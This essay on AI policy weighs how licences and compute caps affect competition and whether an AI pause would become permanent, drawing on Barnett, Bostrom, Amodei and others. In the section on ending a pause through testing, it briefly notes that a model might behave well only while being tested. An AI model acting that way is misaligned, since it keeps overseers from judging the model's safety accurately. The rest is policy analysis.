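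Even a licence that treats everyone equally can burden followers more than leaders. A compliance bill of $5 million adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would double the cost of a run like DeepSeek-V3's. A flat cost is therefore most likely to deter companies that copy old capabilities cheaply, and these companies do much to erode a leader's advantage. The main American laws avoid this for now by covering only very large training runs. V3 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below their thresholds and the EU's.

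The conditions attached to a licence may matter more than its cost. If holders had to keep their models secure and control who used them, nobody could lawfully release an open-weight model that required a licence. Customers would lose the free alternative that now limits what closed developers can charge. But foreign developers could still publish such models, so a law that licensed only domestic training would give incumbents little protection. Incumbents would then have a reason to ask the legislature to ban the use of unlicensed foreign models.

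The effect of a compute cap on the leader's advantage depends on whether existing models are exempt. If the cap applied to everyone, the leader would have to stop at the cap while its rivals caught up, and it would lose its advantage in computing power. If the cap exempted existing models, the owner of a model trained with ten times the permitted computation would keep a lead that no rival could remove by spending more. Rivals would need better algorithms to catch up, which would take about two years if training became three times as efficient each year.

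Vipra and Korinek warn that incumbents may lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Narechania and Sitaraman favour more regulation but concede that licensing users of AI models or cloud computing might raise barriers to entry. But a less competitive market could also be safer. Vipra and Korinek note that companies under strong competitive pressure may release models too early and spend too little on safety research. A legislature could reasonably accept higher prices in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

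Once the safety rationale lapsed, customers would keep paying the higher prices without getting the protection. Drafters could limit this from the start by giving newcomers and incumbents the same review period, charging fees in proportion to the size of the training run, and licensing any company that met the standard. The law might still outlast its rationale, but it would do less to preserve a lead that competitors could otherwise have closed.

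## The argument that an AI pause would become permanent

Licences and caps leave some AI development legal, but a pause would stop the most advanced work entirely. Opponents often object that a pause would never end. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 debate. Alexander (2023) writes in *Pause For Thought* that all the participants thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world.

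Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments will impose open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. The estimate includes the chance that governments adopt such restrictions at all, so the 50% figure implies at least a 50% chance of adoption. It also counts restrictions that are still needed. If a ban lasted 15 years and the danger lasted 20, the ban would count even though it hadn't outlasted its safety reason.

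For a pause to continue long after its reason has gone, four things probably have to be true:

1. Governments adopt it without a firm end date.
2. Nobody can produce a finding that most people accept as grounds for lifting it.
3. The people who gain from it have more influence than the people who lose.
4. Governments can still enforce it as AI becomes cheaper to build.

If each of these had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%.

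### Pauses without an end date

Barnett described three ways an indefinite pause could come about. A legislature might write one into law, as many countries have done with human cloning. A government might keep extending a pause it had called temporary. Or regulators might make the rules so strict that development stopped even though it was still legal, which he thinks happened to American nuclear power.

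His example of an extended pause comes from Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month suspension of its recent decision to let reactors run longer. That summer, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close them all by 2022. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only loosened it in 2010. The pause gave politicians an occasion to return to the older policy, and a large majority openly voted to do so.

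Another of his examples, the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground, fits less well. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. A 1963 treaty permanently banned only some kinds of testing, and it came after the temporary halt had failed.

Existing proposals strengthen the case that an AI pause would lack an end date. An open letter in 2023 asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but Alexander reports that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI couldn't find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. Most people thought such a pause would have changed nothing, because developers needed more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway.

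A longer pause could still have a sunset clause, but anyone who thinks that lifting a pause too soon could kill everyone has a good reason to oppose automatic expiry. If governments adopt a pause because they share that fear, they will probably leave the end date open.

Barnett was willing to consider licensing instead. But American states have rarely abolished licensing requirements, so licensing may also become permanent, as he worried a pause would.

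### What would end each proposed pause

Alexander describes two ways to tie the end of a pause to an event. In a "surgical" pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and resume just before a less careful rival catches up. In a "regulatory" pause, which David Manheim favoured in the debate, frontier development stops until an agency is ready to review new models.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, although they seem to favour eventually building superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task). In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

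In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Lifland responded to Amodei's second essay on the subject with a plan for an immediate pause (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

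| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Surgical pause | The leaders' most advanced work | A rival about to catch up |
| Regulatory pause | New frontier models | A regulator ready to review them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI and research on better algorithms | No set end |
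| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At the earliest, scientific consensus and public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | Nothing to end |
| Amodei's pacing, 2026 | The speed of capability gains | No set end; he hopes to gain a year or two |
| Lifland's plan, 2026 | AI research and development | Failed talks with China, or the terms of a deal |

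The superintelligence statement sets the most explicit conditions for ending a ban. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build the technology safely and controllably. These are minimum conditions, so a government could keep the ban even after both are met. If broad consensus means that nine in ten experts agree, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place by disagreeing.

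The ban would also outlast its safety reason if voters came to believe that superintelligence was safe but withheld their support because they feared for their jobs. The ban's supporters may want this, since the statement also lists economic displacement among its concerns.

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less. The employees want the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes this as a request to prepare for later coordination without changing the pace now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees don't ask for a pause. If such tools let governments slow development by degrees, governments could also loosen the limits by degrees, without ever needing a single vote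 on whether AI is safe.

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Delaying critical capability by two years can require a slowdown that lasts much longer than two years. If critical capability is two years away and development slows to half speed, the slowdown has to last four years to gain two. If critical capability is eight years away and development slows by a fifth, the slowdown has to last ten years for the same gain. Lifting the limits at the end of the slowdown would also be awkward, because models would then be reaching the capabilities that worried Amodei.

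Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the work of building its successors. In a passage that Lifland quotes from his essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But a statutory speed limit would pose the same difficulty as a compute cap, since somebody would have to decide when to raise it.

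Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China. He wants to pause research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks American developers should resume, but as slowly as they can without losing.

China's refusal would be easier to observe than the safety of a model. But the pause would then end because it had become futile, possibly when the danger was greatest. If the talks succeeded, the negotiators would still have to write a condition for ending the international slowdown.

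A pause could also end when models pass enough tests. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. That system would pass five tests in a row 33% of the time, and a system with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time. The tests would quickly expose a very dangerous system but would hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one. Real tests could be less reliable, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it.

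The lack of an agreed finding that AI is safe is therefore a serious problem for bans that depend on consensus or have no stated condition for ending. A surgical pause avoids this problem because it ends when a rival comes close to catching up, whether or not anyone has shown that AI is safe.

### Putting off the decision

Officials might also keep postponing the end of a pause they sincerely intend to lift. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who wants to swim but balks at the cold water. The cause would be hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the immediate future far more weight than anything later and treat two distant dates almost alike.

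Suppose officials put the risk from lifting an AI pause at 10 in the year they lift it, and the benefits at 15 the year after. They give this year's effects full weight and all later effects half weight. Lifting the pause now would be worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 to them, so they keep it in place. Lifting it next year looks worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, so they schedule it for then. But next year they face the same calculation and postpone it again.

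The same delay can occur among people with consistent preferences. A healthy 45-year-old can wait 20 years for safer AI, but an 80-year-old probably can't. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. He presents this as a theoretical possibility and has no data on it.

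Hardware progress may give officials a further reason to hesitate before ending a pause. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same budget buys 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause. Developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended, a situation people in the debate called a compute overhang. Barnett expected governments to fear such a leap and extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger.

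A regulator could keep the pause from becoming permanent by replacing it with a compute cap at the old level and doubling the cap every six months, which would allow a sixteenfold increase over two years. This would require a law that lets the regulator adjust the cap, and enough political patience to follow the schedule.

### Who would gain and who would lose

Most organised funding now supports continued development. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to expand its infrastructure and AI development, and Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft registration to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Investors who paid for rapid growth would lose heavily from a long pause. Some also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's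 president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026.

The positions of the company heads are less clear. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's call in September. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no developer can risk slowing down alone.

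In a simple example, two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and a new model costs $4 billion to build. If both build one, they split the market equally and keep $6 billion each. If only one does, it earns $16 billion and keeps $12 billion, while the other earns $4 billion. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, but if neither could build, both would keep their $10 billion instead of $6 billion.

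An enforced pause would give each of them the full $10 billion. Companies that now oppose a pause might therefore come to like one, particularly if it let them keep selling existing models and stopped newcomers from building better ones. Their investors might still object that the companies had stopped growing.

The public is more hostile to rapid development than the industry is. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports a 2025 poll by the statement's organisers in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The organisers had an interest in the result, and a poll doesn't show how much people would give up for a ban. Alexander thinks ordinary people dislike AI enough to accept a ban, but would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers.

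Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would have a reason unrelated to catastrophe to defend a pause. Barnett warned that such groups could take over a pause that safety campaigners had started. This is one of his better points, because solving the technical problem of controlling AI would make it more useful to employers and could worsen the fear of unemployment.

Security agencies could end up favoring either keeping a pause or ending it. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So the government has already halted access to advanced models and allowed it again within weeks, though these limits didn't stop anyone from training new models.

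A pause that exempted national-security work would give security agencies a stronger interest in keeping the pause. Bostrom warns that such an exemption could move AI work from civilian companies to the military. The agencies would then have advanced AI that no company could lawfully build, and they could defend the pause by citing secret evidence of danger that outsiders could not check.

The people who would lose most from a long pause may never know it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might eventually cure most of the diseases that kill them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But it is hard for people to organise against a pause when nobody has discovered the cures it might have prevented.

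The governments that matter most currently oppose slowing AI development. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto recounts. These governments would probably adopt a pause only after a severe accident or some other shock, which would also change everyone else's position. Current positions are therefore a poor guide to who would defend a pause ten years after governments adopted it.

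The industry's opposition might also fade with time. If a pause lasted long enough, investors would move their money elsewhere and researchers would change careers. Companies still selling older models would remain, but they might have come to favor the pause. Opponents of a pause therefore have the most influence at the start, and it is unclear how much they would keep after a decade.

### Whether governments could keep enforcing a ban

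The price of computing power has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. Barnett concluded from this that even if an international ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might bring the price back down within a decade. His arithmetic is right, since a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 halvings to undo, or between seven and ten years.

However, the calculation assumes that the ban wouldn't slow hardware progress. Sales to AI developers now pay for much of the research at the few companies that make advanced chips. A worldwide ban would end many of those sales, although demand from phones, games and ordinary data centres would continue.

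Better algorithms could weaken a ban faster than cheaper chips would. Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away, with training becoming three times as efficient and the largest training runs growing fourfold each year. If a compute cap froze training runs at their present size and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the capability would arrive in about 11 years. That is a delay of about six years, less than the ten years in Barnett's forecast. The cap would still be law, but it would no longer prevent what legislators adopted it to prevent.

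If the ban slowed research so that algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the same capability would take much longer to reach, about 31 years.

There are good reasons to expect regulation to slow AI somewhat. Researchers couldn't test ideas on larger models, and money and talent would move to other fields. Innovation in most industries also happens in a few places, and when regulation stops it there, other countries don't always take over. China has built new kinds of nuclear reactor, for instance, but based them on American and German designs from the 1960s. If AI followed the same pattern, ordinary regulation might hold it back for about 50 years while the rest of the economy kept growing.

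This contradicts Barnett's view that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. Alexander also doubts that a police state would be necessary, and observes that California has effectively banned much new housing without one. He thinks treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work. He tried an online forecasting tool that predicted transformative AI by 2040, and the most drastic limits on computing power moved the predicted date only to 2070. Most people in the debate agreed that a pause would have to be temporary.

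The reply that a pause would slow research is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. If a pause stopped the training of larger models but let people use existing ones, those models could keep working on better algorithms after human researchers had left. Anyone can also keep a copy of an open-weight model, whereas a country that wants a reactor has to build one.

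To prevent this, governments would have to restrict research itself, including small experiments and perhaps publications. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres and would probably face free-speech challenges in the United States. A pause confined to large training runs is easier to enforce at first but loses its effect sooner.

### How the kind of pause affects its length

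The more completely a pause is enforced, the fewer outside pressures there are to end it. Bostrom compares three kinds on this basis.

A pause that a leading developer imposes on itself is the least likely kind to last too long. It ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop. Such a pause would currently be short, because the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another.

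A government moratorium can last longer than other kinds of pause, and Bostrom sees a greater risk that it would remain in place after it should have ended. He thinks this risk is lower if officials adopt the moratorium for practical reasons than if it follows a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow any system that met a safety standard, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

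An international prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because no country would still be developing AI. Governments would face no pressure from foreign competitors, and no country could show that the technology was safe. By contrast, American reformers who opposed airline regulation and certificate-of-need laws for hospitals could point to places without those rules.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, but his ranking is plausible. It also presents a difficulty for supporters of a pause, because the features that would make one effective would also make it harder to end. He suggests a compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

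### Lifting a pause too early

Supporters of a pause have two main answers to the charge that it would become permanent. One is that people would eventually drop a policy they agreed was pointless. Manheim wrote after the 2023 debate that he was "very much not convinced" that such a policy would stay in place indefinitely. Legislatures do repeal obsolete policies more often than others, which gives his view some support. But this answer applies only once people agree that the danger has passed.

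The other answer is that lifting a pause too early would be a worse mistake. Bostrom's simplest timing model offers a test of this, because he built it to weigh what people lose by waiting. In the model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies. The table applies his formula to two levels of initial risk and assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fifth each year.

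| Length of pause | Expected years of life left, if the initial risk is 50% | Expected years of life left, if the initial risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,330 |
| 7 years | 1,058 | 1,169 |
| 15 years | 958 | 973 |
| 30 years | 682 | 682 |
| 50 years | 430 | 430 |

If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause lasts about seven years. Compared with that, the average person loses about 360 expected years with no pause and about 100 with a 15-year pause. A pause would have to last 29 years to be worse than none. On these assumptions, the supporters are right that lifting a pause too early is worse than lifting it too late, unless it lasts for decades.

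If the initial risk is 5%, any pause shortens the average person's expected life, and a 15-year pause shortens it by about 360 years. Two people who agree about how governments behave can therefore still disagree about which mistake to fear, because they have different views of how dangerous AI is today.

These figures depend heavily on the speculative prospect of a 1,400-year life, and they leave out everyone not yet born. Counting future generations would make extinction a far greater loss and favour longer pauses. But a pause might slow the safety research it is meant to allow. Bostrom expects such research to go fastest once developers have a highly capable system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before releasing the system widely.

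In the first few years of an AI pause, governments would probably lift it too early. Developers and investors would still be rich and organised, each country would fear falling behind the others, and governments have already weakened several AI rules without claiming that the danger had passed. If an international ban survived those years, it would face less opposition, and the risk that it would last too long would grow.

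Ending a pause in stages would make both mistakes less harmful. Officials could raise a compute cap a little, watch what happened and stop if models behaved dangerously. They could lift the first restrictions on weaker evidence than they would need to end the pause all at once, but they would need the power to lower the cap again quickly.
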